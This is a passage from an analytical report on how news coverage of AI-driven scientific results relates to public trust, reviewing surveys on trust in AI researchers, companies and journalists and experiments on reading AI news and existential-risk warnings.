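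| Enzyme system, 2026 | Whether the DNA repeats exist and produce RNA | How much people guided the agents, and whether Mestre's chats played a part |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Every step of the proof | How much of the work Claude did |

In the last three stories, outsiders were better able to check the scientific result than the AI's contribution to it. This is awkward for reporters, since the AI's contribution made each story news. CNN would not normally cover a repeated stretch of DNA in a virus. The claim about the AI's contribution is also the one that matters most to a company selling an AI system.

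Independence mattered less than might be expected. Alpöge had the most obvious conflict of interest of any speaker, yet his mathematical claim is the most secure. Penadés had no funding from Google and told his story honestly, but listeners could still misunderstand it. A researcher's independence is most useful when the audience has no other way to judge a claim. When the evidence is public, even a former employee with a grievance can settle the matter, as Mitchell did.

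Few subjects allow the kind of check that settled the Riemann proof. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) attributes the difference to cost. Mathematicians can often verify a candidate solution at almost no expense as soon as a system produces it, whereas a test in biology is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges the same difficulty. A producer covering an AI-driven result in biology on the day it is announced will therefore usually have to rely on people, but can at least ask what the system had already read. Asking that would have exposed the Bengali error before the broadcast and revealed the 2023 paper behind the superbug story.

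Magazines did not reliably correct what broadcasts had simplified. New Scientist corrected the superbug story, partly because a feature has room for a second quote from the same scientist. The correction to the Bengali claim came from a researcher on Twitter and spread through news sites. The enzyme story did not start with a broadcast. Within two days, MIT Technology Review questioned the claim of discovery, while Smithsonian repeated that the AI had worked mostly on its own.

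## Public surveys: trust in AI researchers and its link to media use

Polls about AI often use the word "trust" without making clear whom or what people might be trusting. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. The average paper used the word more than 100 times, though only about a tenth focused on trust. The word could mean confidence that a system works, or trust in a government, a developer or a chatbot that seems human. Nearly 60% of the studies were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments, so most of this research can describe people's trust but not test what caused it.

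### How Americans rate AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The surveys used the 13-item Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) scale, which covers credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction and benefit. Respondents answered each item on a scale from 1 to 5, and Walter and colleagues scored the answers so that higher numbers are more favourable.

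The respondents belonged to a national probability panel, whose organisers recruit people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. They answered questions about climate science in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about AI science and science in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). The table gives the 2025 averages for eight of the items.

| Item | AI science | Science in general | Gap |
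|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Benefits me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Not cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| Fraud prevented | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

The average of 2.97 for trustworthiness is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. This could mean that the public has no opinion of AI scientists or that it is evenly split. The gap of 0.59 is roughly half a standard deviation, judging by the standard errors Walter and colleagues report.

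Respondents mostly accepted that AI scientists are competent, and thought AI science was about as good as other science at catching mistakes and preventing fraud. They had more doubts about whose values the scientists share, who benefits and what might go wrong. A researcher who goes on the radio to demonstrate expertise would therefore not be addressing listeners' main doubts.

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating mainly to unintended consequences, where AI science had its lowest score. This explanation fits the 2024 data better than the 2025 data. In 2024, AI science trailed science in general by 0.67 on that item, more than on any other. In 2025, that gap narrowed to 0.52, and the largest gap was in trustworthiness. Science in general also scores below the midpoint on unintended consequences, so part of the worry is not specific to AI.

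The overall rating of AI science did not change significantly between the two years. The score for personal benefit rose from 3.15 to 3.34, while the score for trustworthiness went from 2.99 to 2.97. More people may have started to find AI useful without trusting the scientists more.

It is also unclear whom the respondents had in mind. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Some people who rate "AI scientists" may be thinking of ChatGPT or the head of the company that makes it.

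Walter and colleagues found that people who rated AI science higher on credibility, benefit and prudence were more willing to support federal funding for it. In 2025, support was about twice as strongly linked to benefit as to credibility. The ratings and ideology together explained only 20% of the differences in support for funding AI research, compared with 46% for science in general.

### Science media and views of AI science

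In March 2023, the Annenberg survey asked 1,638 panel members about their media use. Walter and colleagues used a regression to relate these answers to the same people's later FASS scores. Each figure in the table is the difference in overall score, out of 5, associated with one more step of use of a type of media, among people with the same ideology and the same use of the other types.

| Type of media | AI science, 2024 | AI science, 2025 | Science in general, 2024 | Science in general, 2025 |
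|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Centrist | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Social media | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Liberal | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fox News | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Far-right | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Christian | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Alternative health | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

People who followed science media more closely had slightly better views of science in general in both years. Their views of AI science were not detectably better than other people's, since neither estimate (0.02 in 2024 and −0.03 in 2025) is statistically distinguishable from zero. The standard errors imply that the true figure was probably between −0.02 and 0.06 in 2024 and between −0.07 and 0.01 in 2025, so a strong positive link is unlikely.

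A significant result next to a non-significant one does not prove that the two differ. In 2024, the figures for science in general (0.06) and AI science (0.02) were close enough that chance could explain the difference. In 2025 they were 0.07 and −0.03, a difference that is much harder to explain by chance. Most of the evidence for a contrast therefore comes from 2025.

Science media may carry enough criticism of AI to cancel out the praise. Regular readers may also know more about the failures of particular systems and reasonably limit their trust. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations because it includes how much people followed a type of media, but not what they read there or whether an AI researcher appeared in it.

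For AI science in 2025, only the links with centrist outlets and social media were statistically significant. With eight types of media, one or two links may well appear by chance in any year, but these two had also appeared in 2024. Both were small. Two people two steps apart in their use of centrist outlets would differ by about 0.2 points out of 5.

Walter and colleagues conclude that media use predicts views of AI science less well than views of science in general. Their models, which include ideology as well as media use, explained 16.5% of the differences between people in their views of AI science in 2024 and 6.7% in 2025, compared with 35.3% and 37.7% for science in general. Ideology alone explained about 7% and 2% for AI science, so media use added 9 or 10 percentage points in 2024 and 5 in 2025. The same subtraction for science in general gives about 15 and 21 points. These estimates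 are rough because the models with and without media use may not cover exactly the same people, but they support the conclusion.

By February 2025, the answers about media use were almost two years old. Some people must have changed their habits, which would weaken any link between media use and trust. But this cannot fully explain why the figure for AI science fell, because the figure for science in general relied on the same answers and did not fall.

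Respondents answered the media questions first, but nobody measured their views of AI scientists in March 2023, so the timing does not show whether their media use or their views came first. The regression adjusts for ideology and the other media but not for education, age or interest in technology. Walter and colleagues leave the question of cause to future studies.

### Other surveys of media use

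Several other surveys have found that people who get more information from the media are more favourable to AI. These surveys mostly asked about AI itself, not about researchers.

Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 American adults. Those who had come across more information about AI in the media supported AI more strongly, while information from conversations made no significant difference. The link between media information and support was stronger among people who felt more anger and less hope about AI. This is some evidence against the idea that enthusiasts seek out more coverage, because enthusiasts would presumably be hopeful. Self-selection is still possible, though, because angry people who keep reading about AI may be more open-minded than those who stop.

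*Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI* (Li and Zheng, 2024) reports a representative two-wave survey of 5,110 people. Social media use predicted more positive attitudes to algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars, the same direction as the Annenberg result for social media. The study also tested whether this was because heavier users saw the technologies as fairer or less threatening. Two waves give better evidence than one, but they don't prove that social media use caused the attitudes.

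*Indirect Media Effects on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* examined a more indirect route in a survey of 1,360 Hong Kong adults. People who paid more attention to information about AI assumed that others were paying attention too. This assumption was related to their sense of how many people use AI and whether others approve of using it, and that sense was in turn related to their own intention to use AI for work or study. An office worker, for example, may start using a chatbot only because all her colleagues seem to use one, without trusting AI or its makers any more than before. Unlike the American survey, the Hong Kong survey also found a role for conversations, though it measured intentions rather than support.

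Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, studied how members of the public frame AI and whether news use predicts those frames. This subject is closer to the content analyses than trust is. A regular news reader may learn to think of AI as progress, or as an uncontrollable danger, without changing their opinion of the people who build it.

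A University of Delaware survey from before ChatGPT, *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, also found that people with more experience of media and technology had more positive views of AI. Its respondents were more hopeful, and only a small percentage thought AI would do more harm than good.

These studies broadly agree with the Annenberg results for centrist outlets and social media, where more use went with a better opinion. They did not look at science media separately, so they do not test the Annenberg finding for science media. They cannot establish cause either.

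### Trust by employer

Polls consistently find that trust in scientists in general depends on who employs them. In *Views on scientists and researchers*, a 2025 survey for the British government, Ipsos asked how far people trust scientists to follow the rules and regulations of their profession. The table gives the share who trusted them a great deal or a fair amount.

| Scientists working for | Share who trust them |
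|---|---|
| Universities | 87% |
| Charities | 84% |
| Environmental groups | 77% |
| Government | 69% |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 60% |
| Other private companies | 48% |

The figure for private companies had fallen from 57% in 2019, and the figure for government from 76%. The other answers were broadly stable. Ipsos found similar differences between employers when the question was about "researchers" or "engineers", so the job title on a caption probably matters less than the employer.

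King's College London and the charity Sense about Science found a similar pattern with a different question. *Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026) reports that 63% of British adults have high trust in scientists in general. High trust means a rating of at least seven out of ten, according to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026). YouGov surveyed 4,262 adults in May 2026. The share with high trust was 54% for climate scientists, 42% for scientists in government and 34% for those in private companies.

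Many people outside this 34% may have given company scientists a rating of five or six, so they do not necessarily distrust them. Only 5% rated scientists in general at three or below. Research Professional News' *Sentiment found to be less upbeat about scientists who work with governments* describes an earlier survey of about 12,000 people in six European countries, in which 11% had an unfavourable view of company scientists and 6% of university scientists. Few people dislike either group, but fewer have strong confidence in company scientists than in university scientists.

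Money is probably a large part of the reason. In the King's survey, 46% agreed that scientists won't publish results that their funders don't like, and 16% disagreed. Wellcome, the foundation that paid for the survey, found in separate research that scepticism about science often comes from concern about political influence and financial interests.

None of these polls asked about AI researchers separately. The figures for company scientists may be more relevant, because scholars with company jobs got most of the news mentions in the Reuters Institute's 2019 study. However, respondents may have pictured a company scientist as someone who tests shampoo, for example, and could think better or worse of someone at an AI company.

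### Researchers and journalists

The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a British advocacy group, asked 8,000 adults whose information about research and development they would trust. In *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), 81% found researchers trustworthy and 38% found journalists trustworthy. Research charities were rated highest, at 84%, and politicians lowest, at 25%.

CaSE also asked about trust on the question of how much the government should invest in research, in which researchers have an obvious interest. Trust in researchers was 7 percentage points lower, at 74%, a larger drop than for charities, universities or journalists. People seem to allow slightly for self-interest. One man in a focus group said that a scientist has a "producer interest" in funding, but that he trusted scientists because they know what is needed.

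CaSE asked about sources of information in general and did not compare a live interview with an article. The large gap in its poll between trust in researchers and trust in journalists therefore does not show that a researcher should speak directly to the audience, on live radio for instance, instead of through a reporter's article. People may trust a researcher more when a journalist has questioned her, even if they don't much trust journalists as a group.

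Journalists did somewhat better in an international survey by CARMA, a media measurement company. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, reports that almost half of respondents trusted journalists when forming an opinion about AI. Academics were the most trusted group, and chief executives were among the least trusted. The survey is one of the few to ask about people who talk about AI, but "academics" includes lawyers and philosophers as well as AI researchers.

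### Media appearances as a way to build trust

The King's survey asked what would make people trust scientists more, allowing each person up to four answers. Research Agenda reports that 28% chose scientists writing or talking about their research in the media. Correcting misinformation (45%), explaining how the work improves ordinary people's lives (44%) and explaining uncertainties (31%) were all more popular. 8% said that nothing would make them more trusting.

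The 28% probably understates how much media appearances could increase trust. Scientists usually use interviews or articles to correct misinformation or explain how a discovery might help people, so the survey options overlap. The answers are better evidence of what people want to hear than of where they want to hear it. People also can't always predict what would change their minds.

Duffy and colleagues found that trust depends less on whether people see scientists as experts than on whether they feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". This fits the American ratings, in which AI scientists did well on competence and badly on shared values. In the King's survey, 44% of people agreed that scientists don't care whether ordinary people understand their work. A clear interview might improve that impression, and so build trust, even if the listener later forgot every fact in it.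 The deficit model leaves out this possibility.

In the British government survey, Ipsos found that people with high "science capital", meaning more interactions with science in daily life, tended to trust scientists, researchers and engineers more, whoever employed them. But people with a scientist in the family or a chemistry degree already had reasons to trust scientists before seeing any programme about AI.

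### AI systems and AI companies

Americans are more doubtful about AI systems than their near-neutral rating of AI scientists might suggest. In a February 2026 poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans did not trust AI much or at all, while 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. Trust varies by task. In another YouGov (2026) poll weeks later, of 1,099 American adults, about 23% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% to make unbiased ones. In Britain, a December 2025 YouGov survey found that 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions.

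Confidence in the companies is also low. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The older Delaware survey found that the public trusted both technology companies and university researchers to develop and use AI, but only a third trusted the government in Washington. Confidence in companies has probably fallen since then, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any fall is unknown.

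British opinion of AI companies looks much the same. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, published in October 2026, found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

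Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured how much Americans trust various groups to use AI responsibly, subtracting the percentage who distrust each group from the percentage who trust it. AI companies scored −14 and news organisations −22. Because the question was about using AI, and respondents may have been thinking of articles written by chatbots, these scores do not show that people believe an AI company over a newspaper.

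Familiarity with AI has not removed these doubts. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of Americans had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and about half used chatbots. Yet 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, far more than expected a positive effect. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect harm, although younger adults use AI more.

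### AI-driven science

Polls on AI-driven science are much harder to find. Biały and colleagues list the subjects of the studies they reviewed, which include security, health care, education, public administration, business and art, but not scientific research.

The closest evidence concerns medicine. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 44% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 84% of AI experts. Only 21% of the public expected a positive effect on the economy. But medical care includes research, chatbots that give health advice, and software that reads scans, and people may feel differently about each. For example, someone might welcome a drug that scientists found with AI but not accept a diagnosis from a chatbot.

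Trust in scientists does not settle the question either. Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn’t extend to science or universities* (2026) reports that scientists and researchers kept strong public support in a CaSE poll of 4,173 people in late July 2026. The poll came before Anthropic's enzyme announcement in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. If people credit scientists for their skill and honesty, they may be unsure how to judge a discovery made mostly by an AI system. Their trust could depend on the system, the scientists who checked the finding or the company that announced it.

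A useful poll would name a particular result and ask separate questions about it. For the enzyme system, it could ask whether people believe that the DNA repeats exist and that Claude found them with little help, and whether they trust Anthropic to describe what happened. A single question about "AI in science" would combine the best-supported claim in that story with the most disputed one.

### Political differences

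In the United States, views of AI scientists have depended much less on politics than views of other scientists have. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale. The difference was 0.85 for scientists in general, and for AI scientists it was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025.

The AI100 panel advised following the example of climate scientists, who had a much better average rating for trustworthiness than AI scientists (3.62 in 2023). But the public was also far more divided about climate scientists, which complicates that advice. The division has many causes besides media appearances, including arguments over fuel taxes and regulation. Still, an average can hide a large group that does not trust the researchers at all.

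Opinion of AI companies has since begun to divide by party. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier there was no meaningful difference. The pattern is reversed for AI scientists, whom liberals rated more highly than conservatives did, though a liberal can consistently admire the scientists and distrust the companies that employ them.

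Confidence in government regulation changed even more. The share of Republicans who lacked it fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share of Democrats who lacked it rose by 20 percentage points to 74%. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one in between, so many respondents were probably judging the president more than any AI policy.

The role of the media in these differences is unclear. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023) analysed 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets showed more aversion to AI than conservative-leaning ones. But in the Annenberg regression, people who used liberal outlets had almost the same opinions of AI science as other people, which suggests that readers do not simply adopt the attitude of the outlets they use. Perhaps liberal outlets criticise companies and their products more than they criticise scientists.

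*In AI We Trust* (2025), based on a representative American survey, found that people with more trust in those who manage AI were more supportive of AI, partly because they saw more benefits and fewer risks. The link between people's media diets and this trust differed between liberals and conservatives, so a single average for all Americans can hide links that are stronger in one group or run in opposite directions. The Annenberg regression adjusts for ideology but gives only one figure for each type of media, so it could miss such a pattern.

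In Britain, views of scientists in general are already divided by party. Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026) gives the King's results by party. Among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, 32% felt that scientists were on their side, compared with 50% of Conservatives, 60% of Labour supporters and 71% of Greens. Among Greens, 84% had high trust in climate scientists, compared with 19% of Reform supporters. The survey doesn't break down views of AI researchers by party, so it cannot show whether they are as divided.

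### Media tone and public trust in the CARMA study

The CARMA study appears to compare coverage and trust directly. Sanchis analysed 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets, and surveyed people in 19 countries. (The report lists 6,300 respondents, but its country figures add up to 6,000.) Between 2025 and 2026, "trust signals" in the coverage fell from 35% to 26%, while public trust in AI rose from 28% to 33%.

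CARMA sells this kind of analysis to companies that want to manage their reputations, and the report ends with advice for press officers. That is no reason to dismiss the figures. However, the report does not explain in detail how CARMA identified trust signals in articles, so outsiders cannot easily check the media side of the comparison.

The public figure is the share of respondents who chose trust as the thing they felt most strongly about AI, from a list that also included excitement, fear and concern, anger and indifference. It can therefore rise even if nobody trusts AI more. For example, someone who felt excitement most strongly in 2025, and trust a little less, would be newly counted as trusting AI in 2026 if their excitement wore off and their trust stayed the same. Sanchis reports that excitement had become more moderate in most age groups, so this may explain some of the rise.

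The report's summary gives a similar rise, from 26% to 30% instead of 28% to 33%. The higher figures most likely leave out people who chose "none of these". Those people were 8% of the total in 2026, and 33% of the remaining 92% is about 30%.

Sanchis suggests that everyday experience of AI now influences people's perceptions more than headlines do. This may be true, but the opposite trends in coverage and trust do not show that coverage has no effect. If a year of using chatbots raised trust by 8 points and more critical coverage lowered it by 3, trust would still rise by 5 points, about as much as CARMA found. To measure the coverage's effect, a researcher would need to know what trust would have been without the critical articles.

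Averages also do not separate people by how much news about AI they read. Trust may have risen among people who read hardly any and fallen among regular readers. Even in the countries that CARMA surveyed, the study does not connect respondents' answers to the articles they saw. It compares only two years and covers online news articles more thoroughly than broadcasts, so it provides little evidence about the effect of seeing a researcher on television.

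Elsewhere in the report, Sanchis notes that stories presenting AI as a "trusted partner" increased as public trust rose, and suggests that the message may be getting through. The report uses the same rise in trust as evidence that people are responding to media messages and as evidence that they are forming their opinions from experience instead. The figures are not enough to choose between these explanations.

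Other research also suggests a less positive trend. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, which describes a British survey, the science policy professor Jack Stilgoe says that people are becoming more concerned about AI and that even its heaviest users are ambivalent. Someone can use AI more, trust it for routine tasks and worry more about its effects in the same year, but CARMA's respondents could choose only one of these feelings.

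## Experiments on reading about AI research

Unlike the surveys, survey experiments can test whether coverage changes trust. Most experiments on AI news use short written texts on a screen, so their results apply better to magazines than to radio or television. Several measure worry about AI or support for it instead of trust.

### AI advances and other scientific advances

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested whether Americans trust an AI advance less than other scientific advances when they read about it. In March and April 2024, they gave short texts to 1,491 adults from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel run by the University of Southern California. They released the paper, *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, in January 2025 and published it in *Technology in Society* later that year.

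Participants were randomly assigned to read about AI (744 people) or other research (747 people). Each person read three paragraphs, one each on linguistics, medicine and dating. The texts came from BBC Science Focus, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and Science Daily, a research news website. After each paragraph, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided."

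The participants who read about AI research reported less trust on all three subjects. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for age, sex and race. The unadjusted differences are nearly the same.

| Subject | AI text | Non-AI text | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language from its rhythm | −0.75 |
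| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Dating | Chatbots such as Replika that offer companionship | The brain chemistry of falling in love | −1.22 |

For medicine, the AI readers scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the non-AI readers. If answers followed a bell curve, about 41% of the AI readers would have scored above the median non-AI reader, compared with half of the non-AI readers. The two groups therefore overlapped a great deal.

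The same calculation gives about 21% for linguistics and 6% for dating. These shares are lower than the 23% and 11% that a standard bell curve table would give, because Nikolova and Angrisani measured the standard deviation across both groups together, and a large gap between the groups increases it. The shares are approximate, since people had only five answers to choose from.

### Unequal pairs of texts

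The paired texts differed in more than whether they were about AI. In the linguistics pair, the AI text described a product, GPT-4, while the other described a finding from a study of babies. Trusting a product means relying on it, while trusting a study means believing it. A reader could believe the text's claim that GPT-4 writes poems and explains quantum mechanics and still not trust it with anything important.

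The mismatch was even greater in dating, where Nikolova and Angrisani compared the chatbot companion Replika with the effects of oxytocin and dopamine on people in love. Many readers may dislike the idea of a relationship with a machine, but few have reason to object to oxytocin. A fairer comparison would have been another service for lonely people, such as a telephone line with human volunteers.

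The two medical texts matched each other best, because both described a new way of dealing with cancer, and medicine also had the smallest gap. Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that people are more willing to accept AI where it might save lives. That is plausible, but the closer match would also produce a smaller gap even if people felt the same about AI in every field.

The texts also differed in whether they mentioned researchers. All three non-AI texts mentioned researchers and what they had found or done, but only the medical text did so among the AI texts. The AI linguistics text credited the company OpenAI. Part of the gap in linguistics and dating may therefore reflect the lower trust in companies that polls have found. The question was about the advance, so the experiment did not measure trust in researchers directly.

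The two medical texts also differed in the strength of their evidence. In the AI text, AI had significantly reduced missed diagnoses in clinical trials, while in the mRNA text, the treatment had worked only in laboratory cells and mice. Irzik and Kurtulmus argue that more reliable research merits more trust, but readers trusted the mRNA advance slightly more despite its weaker evidence. This may be because the mRNA text was more modest, presenting the treatment only as a hope for the medium term. Nikolova and Angrisani also left the source off the mRNA text by mistake, but this would more likely have lowered trust in it than raised it.

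### No group without a text

The experiment had no comparison group that read nothing, and participants did not rate their trust before reading, so the results cannot show whether reading about AI raised or lowered trust.

A 0.2-point gap in trust between the AI algorithm and the mRNA treatment could arise in several ways, and an editor would draw very different lessons from each. If people would have rated both medical advances at 3.0 out of 5 before reading, the texts could have raised trust to 3.4 for the algorithm and 3.6 for the treatment, or lowered it to 2.6 and 2.8. The gap would also be 0.2 points if people already trusted the algorithm that much less and neither text changed their minds.

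Nikolova and Angrisani write that exposure to AI news "decreases trust", which is correct only in comparison with the other texts. In their Brookings summary for general readers, *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, they conclude that "people still tend to mistrust AI when they read about it", but the reading may not have contributed to that mistrust.

They do argue that the texts themselves made the difference. The two groups reported similar awareness of AI or science before they started, and the gap was about the same at every level of awareness. But awareness is different from trust, and someone who had barely heard of Replika could still have already disliked chatbots and given the text a low mark because of it.

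Asking people about their trust before they read would have helped, as would adding a third group that read about something unrelated. A later survey of the same people would also have been useful, because they answered only immediately after each text.

### Fear, excitement and expected benefit

After each text, people also rated how well they understood the advance, whether it could benefit humanity, and whether it made them feel afraid or excited. Nikolova and Angrisani used these answers to divide the gap in trust into parts, one for each rating. For example, if people who read about AI were more afraid, and frightened people trusted less, they assigned part of the gap to fear. The table shows each part in standard deviations.

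| Part of the gap linked to | Linguistics | Medicine | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.124 |
| Expected benefit | 0.076 | 0.075 | 0.335 |
| Fear | 0.120 | 0.017 | 0.126 |
| Excitement | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.195 |
| None of these | 0.405 | 0.022 | 0.444 |
| Whole gap | 0.747 | 0.227 | 1.224 |

The four answers account for 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in linguistics. Fear was the largest of the four in linguistics and expected benefit in dating. In medicine it was excitement. (The paper's text at one point puts societal benefit first in medicine, but its table does not.)

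This division is weaker evidence than the overall gap. People were randomly assigned texts to read, but their excitement was not randomly assigned, and they rated their trust and their feelings at the same time, so distrust may have dampened their excitement rather than the reverse. The choice of texts may also matter here, because many people would find a possible treatment for an aggressive cancer more exciting than a better way to read images, even if no AI were involved.

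Understanding played a small part in trust across all three subjects, and almost none in medicine. This fits poorly with the deficit model, which suggests that people trust AI less because they don't understand it. However, participants rated their own understanding, and people can misread a paragraph yet feel sure they understood it.

The gap in medicine was about 0.35 standard deviations among women and 0.03 among men, and the figure for men is too small to distinguish from zero. Both medical texts were about cancers of the female reproductive system, so many women may have read them as possible patients. A repeat with texts about prostate cancer could show whether the subject was the reason. Nikolova and Angrisani chose this analysis after the experiment, which makes a repeat more necessary. They also looked for differences by personality, but only two of 15 tests were significant at the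 usual 5% level, so those results are weak evidence.

### Warnings about AI

Experiments with a comparison group that sees no AI coverage can show the direction of an effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used such a group to test the common complaint that researchers who warn that AI could wipe out humanity draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and fake pornography.

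Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The headlines came from real articles, but Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

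The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on views of immediate harms was inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is consistent with distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the expected impact was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance.

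Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But the critics' argument is partly about how governments and editors spend limited time and money, which readers' ratings don't measure.

None of these results is about trust. A viewer who hears a researcher's warning may worry more about AI and trust the researcher more for giving it, or may decide the researcher is an alarmist. Hoes and Gilardi's figures are consistent with both reactions.

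*Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes* reports an online experiment in which people read articles that gave both sides. Readers saw greater risks, but not greater benefits, when an article placed AI's effects in the near future. The experiment drew on the idea that people think about distant events in general terms, which favours the attractions, and about near events in practical terms, which brings out the problems. If the result holds for broadcasts, a researcher who tells an interviewer that a system is two years away may alarm listeners more than one who says the same system is twenty years away. This experiment did not measure trust either.

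Very short messages may have little effect on support for AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, added one-sentence arguments and pictures to a national American survey. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no argument, 59% among those who saw a favourable one and 55% among those who saw a warning. The survey was done before ChatGPT was released, when fewer people had used a chatbot or had a strong opinion of one.

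### Researchers on television, before and after

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for public awareness of extinction risks, tested seven real articles and videos on 350 Americans, showing each item to 50 people. In a CNN video, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for a pause in AI experiments. In a CNBC video, Gary Marcus argued for a six-month pause. The other items were articles and videos from The Economist, Time and Fox News.

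Before and after the item, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. They also estimated the chance that AI would do so and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Named AI or ranked it higher afterwards | Rise in average estimated chance | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell on CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| Marcus on CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
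| The Economist | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |

These are large changes for a single item, but the design probably exaggerates them. Someone who has just watched a professor warn about AI and is then asked the same question again can easily guess what the survey is testing. The Observatory had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much people would have changed their answers after watching something else.

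The Observatory also asked whether people trusted the outlet. More than 80% had some trust in CNN, CNBC, The Economist and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. The Observatory suggests that warnings work better when they come from trusted outlets. This could be true, but the items also differed in content. The Fox News video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while the CNN and CNBC videos gave a professor's case for a pause. The estimates also fit this explanation poorly, because the Fox News video raised them about as much as The Economist did. With 50 people per item, a figure of 48% could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

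The Observatory studied trust in the outlet and treated it as a possible cause of persuasion, not as a result of the broadcast. The survey therefore does not show whether viewers trusted Russell, Marcus or AI researchers in general more after watching.

A repeat of the April 2023 study would probably find smaller changes, because fewer participants would be new to the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Before seeing an item in that study, 12% of participants named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. The figure has since reached 34%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The method is rough, and some participants did not take every question seriously, as an earlier update, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, acknowledges. Even so, the increase is large enough to matter when applying the 2023 results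 today.

### Trust in journalism

News about AI can also affect trust in the people who report it. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) expected warnings about AI-generated falsehoods to increase trust in journalism. They reasoned that people who become unsure what is real will turn to reporters, who check facts for a living.

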